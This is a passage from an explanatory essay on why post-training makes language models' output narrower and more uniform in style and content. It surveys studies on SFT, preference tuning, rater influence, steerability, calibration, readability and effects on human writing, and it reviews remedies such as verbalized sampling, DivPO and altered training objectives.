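None of the four changes is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish Mahapatra's conclusion that tuning on instructions and preferences has no effect on style. The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and the ratios vary so widely between features that even a very large change could fail to reach significance. In the tuned OLMo model, for example, headings account for more than 80% of the average. The two Llama pairs, which Mahapatra singles out as having gone through RLHF, moved in opposite directions.

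Even before post-training, the base models used these features three to twelve times as often as the human sample did, on average. Mahapatra attributes this to the prompts, all 15 of which ask for an expository essay, on remote work or climate change for example, while the human sample mixes every kind of document. Essays contain more headings and lists than most text, and once a model has written one list item, it is likely to write another. If that is right, part of the difference between chatbot prose and ordinary human prose comes from what people ask chatbots to write, not from raters or demonstrations.

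Pretraining can't be the whole explanation. When Reinhart and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same texts to continue, only the tuned ones drifted far from human style, so post-training must have caused at least that difference.

Developers' choices seem to matter as well. In *The Last Fingerprint*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, the tuned version used none, and an OpenAI model used 14. The comparison didn't include OpenAI's base model, so some of those 14 may come from pretraining. But Meta's tuning reduced both em dashes and markdown, which suggests that post-training doesn't always strengthen the same habits.

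### How raters can act through demonstrations

After preference tuning, a style that 60% of raters prefer can appear in 97% of answers. SFT has no such amplification built in. It trains the model to give each token of a demonstration a high probability, and a perfectly fitted model would reproduce the mix of styles in its demonstrations. If 60% of the demonstrations for some kind of question use lists, the model should use lists 60% of the time. By this reasoning, SFT produces a narrow model when the demonstrations have little variety.

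In practice, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also leave a model narrower than its demonstrations. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned several models, including three that had only been pretrained, and confirmed that the range of their answers shrank. They propose that the model neglects patterns that are rare in the demonstrations and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also argues that SFT narrows models by pushing them to copy the limited range of their examples, and reports that larger models narrow more.

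Klypa and Cherednichenko's experiments show that a model can narrow without training on any preference pairs, but they don't rule out the influence of raters. The main set of demonstrations was Alpaca, whose answers came from text-davinci-003, the same RLHF model whose answers trained Kirk's SFT model.

Raters' preferences can reach demonstrations in several ways. The same people may rank answers and write demonstrations, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. Developers who instruct raters in a style guide to reward clear structure will probably instruct writers to provide it. Developers can also select demonstrations by rating, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly scored samples. Or they can use a finished assistant's answers as demonstrations, which is now common in open projects.

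Olmo 3's preference pairs came largely from models, but some of its Instruct demonstrations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. If human raters influenced the Instruct models' style, they may have done so mostly through SFT, which is supposed to precede any influence from raters. Narrowing that a researcher attributes to SFT can therefore result from another company's RLHF.

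The idea that demonstrations cause the narrowing goes back at least to 2022. Janus, then at Conjecture, first suspected that text-davinci-002 had overfitted to a pattern in its fine-tuning data of answering controversial questions without alienating anyone. The question "Are bugs real?" might have looked controversial enough to trigger the same kind of answer. After more experiments, Janus no longer thought this explanation was sufficient.

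Copying from an assistant could also narrow a model for reasons unrelated to raters. Any two teachers, however they were trained, produce a narrower range of writing than the web contains. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on machine-written text from more varied sources can reduce the collapse, which fits the recovery in Olmo 3's second round of SFT. So the number of teachers matters, apart from any rater preferences they inherited. Separating these two effects would require comparing a few human writers who had no style guide with an equal number of assistants answering the same prompts.

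### The lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced one stock story to the training data. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using bare prompts such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5%. Eighty-eight percent contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elara", "clockmaker" and "librarian".

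Published fiction can't explain how often the models use the name "Elias", which occurs 2,428 times per million words in their stories but 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. The name is also rare in the web text used to pretrain Olmo 3. It is more common in the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, at 53 times per million words, but that is still far below the rate in the generated stories.

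The share of these training stories that contain any of the 11 words rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair, so the rise doesn't show whether the preference data favour gentle stories about lighthouse keepers. DPO would amplify such a preference, but the pairs contain none if the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often.

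Imitation may also explain more than the 3.0% suggests. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, so they presumably answer specific requests, while the generated stories answer requests that specify nothing. If the few bare requests in the SFT data were usually answered with lighthouse stories, a model could learn the habit from demonstrations alone. Hamilton and Mimno suspect instead that the lighthouse keeper remains because training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, but they leave that for future work.

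### An experiment that would settle it

These studies compare training stages, but each stage changes the data, the method and the starting model at once. An experiment to isolate the raters' effect would have to keep all three fixed and change only how people judge the answers.

Researchers could fine-tune one base model on demonstrations by many writers who had no style guide. They would sample pairs of answers from the tuned model, then randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs under different conditions. One group would work at the usual pace with the usual instructions. Another would get several more minutes per pair to check the claims and be paid for the extra time. A third would have the usual time but be told to ignore layout and tone. The researchers would create a final set of labels by choosing each winner with a coin toss.

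The researchers would then tune a copy of the model on each set of labels, with the same β and number of steps. They would repeat every run several times because chance can decide which answer a model settles on. They would need to measure repetition among answers to the same prompt and count headings, lists and hedges across prompts, since these two kinds of narrowing can have different causes.

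If the objective causes most of the repetition, the model tuned on coin tosses should repeat itself about as much as the others. If raters determine the register, the models should differ in their use of lists and hedges according to the instructions their raters received. If hurried judging is the problem, giving raters more time should be enough to bring back some hedges and plain prose. If SFT causes most of the narrowing, the model should already be narrow before any rater sees an answer. Repeating the experiment with demonstrations copied from a current assistant would show how much of the style a model inherits.

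Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though the ratings would not be prohibitively expensive. Two extra minutes on each of 64,000 comparisons, the number in Kirk's study, would take about 2,100 hours. At the £13 an hour that Hosking and colleagues paid, that would cost roughly £28,000.

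## What does the narrowing cost, and what does it buy?

Most people ask a chatbot a question only once, so they never see the other answers the model could have given. They lose nothing if those answers are all alike, and they benefit if training has improved the one they get. The narrowing hurts people who want several different answers or something other than the default, and anyone who reads the work of many people using similar models.

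### A better first answer

Karouzos and colleagues gave each Olmo 3 model 16 attempts at each school mathematics problem, and every model, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once. The finished Think model's much higher score on first attempts therefore came mostly from consistently solving problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

The gain looks just as large in creative writing, where variety matters more. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, although the tuned models lost 63% of the base model's semantic diversity. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, was 6.9 for 16 stories from the base model and about 2.6 for 16 from a tuned model. The RL-Zero models, which were trained without demonstrations or preference pairs, kept nearly all the diversity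 but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model.

The 97% may overstate how much human readers would prefer the tuned stories. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, and Tutone and colleagues found that an AI judge favoured AI stories that people rated about the same as human-written ones. Each comparison also used only one story per model, so the judge could not penalise repetition across stories. A reader who had already read fifteen stories from the tuned model might choose differently.

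### Variety among acceptable answers

A base model's variety is worth little if most of it is unusable. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measured diversity only among outputs of acceptable quality. They wrote 108 programming tasks that describe the input but not what to do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs as the same if they always returned the same outputs.

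In its simplest form, the measure is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number sampled. If a model writes 32 programs, of which 10 work and all 10 are distinct, it scores 10/32, or 31%. If another model writes 32, of which 28 work but only 16 of those are distinct, it scores 16/32, or 50%, even though more of its working programs are duplicates.

When Shypula and colleagues ignored quality, preference-tuned models were often less varied than SFT models. When they took quality into account, preference-tuned models were more varied, for both programs and stories. Most of the advantage on programs came from models trained with reinforcement learning, since the difference between SFT and DPO was not statistically significant. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models, but they scored higher on quality-adjusted variety because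 more of their programs worked.

Someone who can generate many answers and discard the failures may therefore get more usable variety from a preference-tuned model. But the study doesn't show that increasing the share of good answers requires making them more alike. Its standard for programs is also low, because a program that just returns its input would pass.

The result for stories depends heavily on an AI judge, which scored both quality and similarity from 0 to 1. A pair's diversity score is the product of its two quality scores, multiplied by one minus the similarity. Two stories that each have quality 0.5, with similarity 0.2, score 0.20. Two that each have quality 0.9, with similarity 0.6, score 0.32, so they count as more diverse even though they are much more alike. The measure also captures little about register.

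### Asking more than once

Sampling a model repeatedly is less useful when its answers are similar. In majority voting, for example, a user collects several answers to a problem and keeps the most common one. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on school mathematics problems, voting with 16 answers per problem raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, but the Think model's by only 0.4.

The Think model had little room to improve, so that comparison exaggerates the loss from narrowing. A fairer comparison is between the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model answering without its usual written reasoning, since both solved about 49% of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7. This is only one pair of models, and the Think model had not been trained to answer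 without written reasoning.

### Moving a model off its default

A narrow default does little harm if a user can easily override it. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default is still useful to a vegan if it switches to vegan ones when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether tuning also weakens this ability to adapt, which they call steerability.

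The researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers. Each question belonged to one of six cultural dimensions. For example, whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible reflects attitudes to uncertainty. They trained separate copies of a model towards each side of each dimension, then tested them on new questions, sometimes asked neutrally and sometimes with an instruction to follow a particular principle. A question counted as steerable only if the model could follow instructions for both sides.

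The models were highly steerable at first. As training continued, they chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions, and instructions to take the other side increasingly failed. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF. With DPO and RLHF, the models lost more steerability when the KL penalty was weaker. The loss also extended to topics left out of the training.

The models could have been refusing to follow the instruction or unable to identify what it called for. To check, Dierking and colleagues asked them which of the two answers expressed a given principle. The models usually failed this matching test on the same questions where steering failed, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. The final Llama 3.1 models scored almost zero on both steering and matching, down from earlier levels. A little extra training on matching answers to principles restored both scores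 to above 90%, though the matching questions were worded much like the steering instructions, which may have helped. The models largely kept their new default after this training.

The near-zero scores probably overstate the loss. The researchers trained the Llama models on full-sentence answers but tested them on the letters A and B. After RLHF, most of these models gave the two letters a combined probability below 40%, so the test compared two replies the models had become less likely to give. Steerability also declined when models answered in their own words, but later. Some models could still argue for a side they no longer picked in the multiple-choice test.

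This study compares the same model before and after training, so its result can be attributed to training. But SFT also caused the loss, so preference tuning is not the only cause. The preferences came from labels that favoured one side, not from raters' judgements, and commercial developers train on many objectives at once. The experiments also concern values, so they don't show whether a model tuned to sound confident becomes harder to steer towards hedging or plain prose.

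### Telling sure answers from guesses

An expert usually sounds surer about some things than others, which helps a listener decide what to check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 25 of them wrong, and hedges 30, including 20 of the wrong ones. A reader with time to check 30 answers can choose the hedged ones and catch 20 errors. If the model gives the same answers in a uniformly confident tone, the reader can't tell from the tone which ones to check, and checking 30 at random will catch 7.5 errors on average.

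Readers may not notice that anything is missing. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on plain answers as readily as on emphatic ones, and *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) notes that users tend to equate high confidence with reliability. Misleading confidence may also lead users to doubt accurate answers, as Moore (2026) points out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

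Bringing back hedges would help only if the model could put them on the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) had 13 models evaluate their own work and state their confidence. On a 0-to-1 scale, their confidence was on average only 0.005 higher when the evaluation was correct than when it was wrong. In 21 of 52 model-dataset pairs, it was higher when the evaluation was wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that models' confidence in their answers was largely independent of accuracy.

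Other ways of estimating confidence work better, but still not very well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) simulates a confidence signal of about average quality, which ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% with this signal, a model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it hedged those answers instead, it would express doubt about more than half of what it got right. A uniformly confident tone therefore hides some useful information, but less than the example of 100 answers suggests.

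Semantic entropy, one of the better signals of a model's uncertainty, measures how much its answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. Mode collapse could make it less useful, because a model that repeats one wrong answer will look certain. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that confident errors and sameness are two forms of the same problem, a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. By this argument, GPT-4o is overconfident when it is asked for a random number from 1 to 10 and picks 7 more than 60% of the time.

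The studies of finished models can't show that preference tuning caused the models' overconfidence. The best evidence that it did is still Leng and colleagues' comparison of models just before and after tuning.

### Sentences that are hard to read

Chatbot prose can be hard to read even though raters like orderly answers. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that recent models often use constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or more difficult reading. Examples include nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it"), long strings of nouns, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe people or animals, as when an asymmetry "bites".

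Clark and colleagues collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. All nine of the recent large models used more rare word combinations and more inanimate subjects of this kind than comparable human writing. They also translated each sentence into Japanese and back, to see whether the model could have expressed the same content more simply. The translated versions generally contained fewer of the difficult constructions. Machine translation tends to simplify text anyway, but it changed the output of the small Llama models much less, so this tendency can't explain the whole difference.

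In the Olmo 3 family, the overuse of rare word combinations grew from the base model to the Instruct model and again to the Think model. This suggests that post-training is a cause, but Clark and colleagues think training with automatic checks for correct answers contributes more than human feedback. Human feedback tends to reward longer answers, while training a model to solve problems in limited space may encourage it to compress its language.

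To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model learned to leave out optional words such as "that". Without a KL penalty, it chose the shorter version more than 98% of the time in the two trained constructions with an optional "that", whereas people vary their choice with the context. The habit spread to similar constructions the model had not been trained on, but to only one of four less closely related ones. This shows that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that this happened in commercial models.

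If Clark and colleagues are right, dense prose is a side effect of training with fewer human judgements, and a rater who dislikes it could help correct it. Developers can evidently reduce it, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features. The study did not test readers, so we don't know from it how much comprehension suffers. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) examined real conversations about finance and found that requests for clarification were related to combinations of an answer's length, density and readability. Shortening every answer might therefore not make it clearer.

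### Many people using similar models

The drawbacks described so far affect individual users. Another arises only when many people use similar models, and it can arise even if every user is satisfied. If a thousand job applicants ask a chatbot to polish their cover letters, every letter may improve while the applicants become harder to tell apart.

Even if each model's output is repetitive, the combined output of many people can stay varied if they use models with different patterns. Qiu and colleagues found that models resemble one another more in content than in style, so using a variety of models should protect variety of style better than variety of ideas.

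*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) is an early study and the clearest test of whether tuning makes people's own writing more alike. Padmakumar and He recruited experienced writers to produce 300 essays on ten topics. Each person wrote one essay alone, one with the base model davinci and one with the RLHF model text-davinci-003. According to Shypula and colleagues' summary, essays written with the tuned model were less diverse than those written with the base model. Including the base model separates the effect of post-training from the effect of having AI help at all. But text-davinci-003 had learned from both demonstrations and raters' preferences, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

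Larger and newer studies lack a base-model condition. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Nearly 780,000 of them were Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, mostly from 2018 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, writing complexity varied less in all three, although its variance had already been falling among the abstracts. The estimated share of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. Other things also changed after 2022, so the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused the decline.

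Sourati and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrote 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that the variance of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. But their detailed figures for two instructions, to rephrase the text or to correct its grammar, show that variance fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text, and rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts.

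Rewriting also hid clues about the writers. Sourati and colleagues took other texts by people whose traits were known, trained classifiers to predict those traits, and then applied the classifiers to rewritten versions. For age group, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. For political affiliation, it fell from 0.664 to 0.591, still well above the 0.490 expected from guessing. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so new ones trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the clues. Losing these clues can also benefit writers by making surveillance and discrimination harder.

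The experiment shows that these assistants make texts more alike, but not that preference tuning is the reason. A human copy editor who applied one house style to 1,000 stories might also reduce their variance.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied the content of people's writing as well as its style. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 used it little or not at all to produce text, and their essays resembled those of the people without access. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and the share of their essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher than among people without access. Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

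The neutral essays fit the inoffensive register, but the study's design doesn't establish that the model made them neutral. Although the study randomly assigned access to the model, participants chose how much to use it. Those without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Another limitation is that an AI judge classified the essays' positions.

A second experiment avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and gave them to three current assistants along with expert feedback on the drafts. The students' own revisions had changed the essays a little, in various directions, while the assistants changed them much more and in a common direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the assistants cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while the students' revisions typically changed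 the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reasoning, and dropped the "perhaps". Embedding similarity can miss a reversal like this one, but Sourati and colleagues had relied on it to conclude that rewriting preserves meaning, because most rewritten texts scored above 0.95 against the originals.

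The edited essays tended to move towards supporting self-driving cars rather than becoming uniformly neutral, so the common direction depends on the subject. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that RLHF may encourage text that persuades most people, but they did not test models without RLHF.

Researchers also found signs of a collective effect in peer review. A detector classified 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews for a major machine learning conference as AI-generated. Among about 9,000 papers with one human and one AI-generated review, the average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. Human reviewers commented more often on clarity and relevance, while the AI reviews were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility. People who hand their reviews to a chatbot may differ from those who don't, so the model may not account for the whole gap. But if many reviewers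 use similar models, authors will repeatedly face the same priorities, even when each review seems reasonable on its own.

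## What brings the lost range back?

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to recover some of the lost variety, and any user can do it. The other remedies change how a system picks each word, how developers train the model, or how they collect ratings. Most studies of these remedies measure variety of content and provide little evidence about register.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, also devised a prompt to counter it, verbalized sampling. Before making the actual request, the user tells the model to "generate a set of five possible responses", give each a numeric probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. For more unusual answers, the user can ask for ones with a probability below 0.10.

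When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for a story about a bear, they repeatedly got an old bear walking through morning mist or an autumn forest. With verbalized sampling, they got a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle, a constellation that descends to Earth, and a bear who wakes from hibernation in a forest of glass.

The tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt collected in groups of five. The table compares the method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. Embedding diversity is one minus the average similarity, as a percentage. People rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

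| | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: embedding diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories: embedding diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes: embedding diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems: human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories: human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes: human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of direct requests. Asking for a plain list of answers, without probabilities, achieved nearly 90% of that gain for jokes, about two-thirds for poems and 60% for stories. When people judged the stories, however, they saw a clear gain in diversity from verbalized sampling and almost none from the plain list.

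*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions, with up to 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o had a coverage score of 89.8% when asked for all the answers and 68.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.6% and 79.2%.

When models had to produce a set of answers, an AI judge scored smaller models' writing lower, but larger models' scores fell less. Variants that let the model reason first, or ask for more answers in later turns, even improved the larger models' scores. Quality also drops when the model has to write too many answers at once, so Zhang and colleagues asked for five at a time.

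They also used the poem task to measure the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's diversity through post-training. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. After DPO, direct requests kept only 23.8% of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. These figures come from one model family and one kind of writing.

### Do different prompts collapse to different modes?

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by saying that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any request. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke. The most typical reply to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied set, which should resemble the range the model learned in pretraining.

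Verbalized sampling was tested by asking models to name a US state. Direct requests returned California about 95% of the time. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a public pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

The result fits the explanation, but the model may simply have learned which states people mention most. Tuned models can often describe a distribution they can't sample from, and verbalized sampling turns sampling into description. That works for states, but a model may be much worse at describing the distribution of possible bear stories.

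Part of the gain has a simpler explanation, which is that a model writing its second joke has the first in its context and can avoid repeating it. West and Potts found that tuned models avoid repeats this way when they list random numbers. This would explain why a plain list does nearly as well for jokes, but not why people saw an improvement in stories only when the prompt included a request for probabilities.

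In Zhang and colleagues' simulated conversations, models played people being persuaded to donate to charity. Verbalized sampling made the donations more like those of real participants and the wording more varied, but the models still used more complex language than people did.

### Why raising the temperature helps little

Temperature acts on one token at a time. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, a temperature of t changes it to:

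qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/t) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/t)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. This makes unsuitable tokens more likely, as well as good alternatives. Suppose a model is about to name a character. Its favourite name has a probability of 99%, another good name has 0.9%, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the favourite falls to 84% and the other good name rises to 3%, but the unsuitable tokens together rise to 13%.

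In a real model, some unsuitable tokens are much more likely than others, which makes the effect smaller. But the risk of picking one recurs at every token, and even if it were only 1% each time, about 87% of 200-token answers would contain at least one unsuitable token.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Diverse Preference Optimization* when they asked an instruction-tuned Llama model to invent random people. It named more than 10% of them Astrid, and changing the temperature sharply reduced quality without solving the problem. Some decoding methods limit this loss of quality by discarding the least likely tokens before sampling, but they can't recover good alternatives that tuning has made just as unlikely.

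### Letting the base model choose some of the words

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a base model and its tuned version write each answer together. A simple rule determines which model writes each word. In the best version, the tuned model writes if its most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes if its most likely next token has a probability below a chosen threshold, because several continuations are then plausible. The tuned model writes in all other cases.

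With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the base model might choose a holiday destination because no place has a probability above 8%. The tuned model would then finish a phrase whose next word is nearly certain. In practice, the base model contributes most at the start of an answer, when a story's characters and setting are still undecided.

Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% combined improvement in diversity and quality over the best earlier methods that need no retraining. Four expert annotators also compared the joint answers with the tuned model's answers. On one set of prompts, they judged the joint answers more varied in content in 77% of comparisons and in format in 75%. On real chat requests, the figures were 58% and 73%. The format result is one of the few direct signs that a remedy widens register, though the annotators agreed only modestly about diversity.

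The annotators also rated the joint answers higher for quality than the tuned model's answers (4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on the first set of prompts), even though a reward model scored the two about equally. The reward model's scores may not have reflected what the annotators disliked about the tuned model's answers.

Wang and colleagues gave each method a single score for diversity and quality across its settings. The best switching rule scored 0.474, only slightly higher than the 0.451 for switching at random, although random switching did worse on measures of meaning. Combining two tuned models scored only 0.014, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the base model.

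Much of the joint output is still similar. On the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues used, only 15% of it fell below a similarity of 0.6, compared with 5% to 8% for a tuned model with standard sampling. Answers can also end early if the threshold gives the base model too much control. The method needs access to both models, and companies rarely release the base versions of their leading assistants. Wang and colleagues also warn that more varied output could include more harmful output, so developers would still need content filters.

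### Training on rare good answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) uses the same training step as DPO but chooses the preference pairs differently. Lanchantin and colleagues sample many answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model. They use the rarest high-scoring answer as the chosen one and the most common low-scoring answer as the rejected one.

A setting called ρ determines which answers count as high- or low-scoring. At ρ = 30%, the high group contains answers within the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest reward, and the low group contains those within the bottom 30%. Here are six invented jokes, with rarity measured by the model's own probability:

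| Joke | Reward | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30% | High |
| B | 8 | 2% | High |
| C | 7.5 | 10% | High |
| D | 5 | 1% | Neither |
| E | 2 | 15% | Low |
| F | 0 | 3% | Low |

The rewards run from 0 to 10, so the high group starts at 7 and the low group ends at 3. Ordinary DPO with the best and worst answers would pair A with F and make A, already the model's most common joke, even more common. DivPO pairs B with E. Joke D is the rarest but isn't good enough to be chosen.

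Training then minimises the DPO loss for this pair:

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)] − β ln[π(E)/π_ref(E)] )

At first the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of B to 4% and halves that of E to 7.5%. With β = 0.1, the expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626, but nothing in this pair pushes the probability of joke A up.

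The largest gain came on a narrow task, inventing random people. Lanchantin and colleagues asked each model for 10,000 people with a first name, birthplace and occupation, then divided the number of different values by the number of valid answers. This share averaged 24% for the starting model and 9% after DPO on freshly generated answers. The DivPO version that measured rarity by word frequency reached 54%, and nearly all its answers were still valid.

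A second task asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. DivPO's answers at ρ = 30% were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, with a 6.4% lower reward. The original Llama model then wrote one-paragraph stories from each method's words, and the stories based on DivPO's words contained only 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's. Because DivPO supplied only the keywords, the experiment doesn't show that it changes prose style.

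*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) also changes the preference pairs, but takes some of their answers from the base model. The tuned model rewrites these answers, filters remove unsafe or unhelpful ones, and the final pairs favour answers that add something different. This could bring back the base model's ideas, but the rewriting would probably give them the tuned model's usual style.

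### Changing the objective

The KL penalty both rewards variety and discourages text that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum and colleagues give these two effects separate weights:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is its cross-entropy with the reference model. Setting α = β gives the standard objective. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its optimal probability is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α). A developer can therefore raise α to get more variety without tying the policy more closely to the reference model.

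Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and 80% of raters prefer one of them. The policy gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time at α = 0.1, 99.9% at α = 0.2, 94% at α = 0.5 and 80% at α = 1, where it matches the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues found that quality begins to fall before α reaches 1, so the best setting in practice still heavily favours the majority's answer.

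They tested the method on small Mistral models. Across nine combinations of diversity and quality measures, it gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. Its objective evens out the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens, so extreme settings didn't produce mostly nonsense. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest school mathematics problems, it beat ordinary DPO by 10%, but ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium problems.

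GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method picks a threshold τ for a good answer and, among the answers above it, takes the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward:

R(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

Suppose the reference model gives the anchor 40% of the time and another good answer 10% of the time. With R(z) = 1 and β = 0.1, the rarer answer gets a reward of 1 + 0.1 × ln 4, or about 1.14. The increase multiplies its odds relative to the anchor by four. Since the anchor was four times as likely to begin with, the optimal policy gives both equally often. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

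When the task was to pick 1 or 2 at random, many runs with the new reward gave the two numbers almost equally often, while nearly all ordinary runs collapsed to one. The results for chat were less clear. The better of two versions produced an average of 4.62 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 4.01 for the starting model and 3.96 for GRPO, a standard method. It also scored higher on a reward model that wasn't used in training. But its embedding diversity was 0.193, the same as for GRPO and below the starting model's 0.220.

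The method depends heavily on the threshold, because any bad answer the reward model scores above it becomes as likely as the good ones. Long text is also a problem, because one acceptable answer can be far less probable than another just for being longer.

Sinha and colleagues propose a related remedy for the feedback loop they described, which is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. Common outcomes then no longer gain influence from being common. This is simple when a task has a few distinct outcomes, but for prose a developer would first have to decide which answers count as the same outcome.

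### Teaching one model several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different answers under numbered roles. The instruction for each role is only its number, such as "You are role 1", with no description of a personality. The model answers each prompt once in each of six roles. An answer earns a reward for quality and, if it is good enough, another for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five answers. The quality threshold depends on how well the original model answers the same prompt. Without the threshold, a model could earn the second reward by writing something irrelevant.

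The paper takes its title from a test that requested a shade of blue 100 times. The trained model named 40 different shades, 122% more than the original model. On open-ended chat requests, embedding diversity rose from 0.132 to 0.482, while a version of DivPO trained for comparison reached 0.274. The average score on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. When a user leaves out the role, the model gives its usual single answer.

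The gains were uneven. When the task was to propose a future scientific paper, diversity barely increased and quality fell slightly. In a version that reasons before answering, diversity on a set of creative prompts rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

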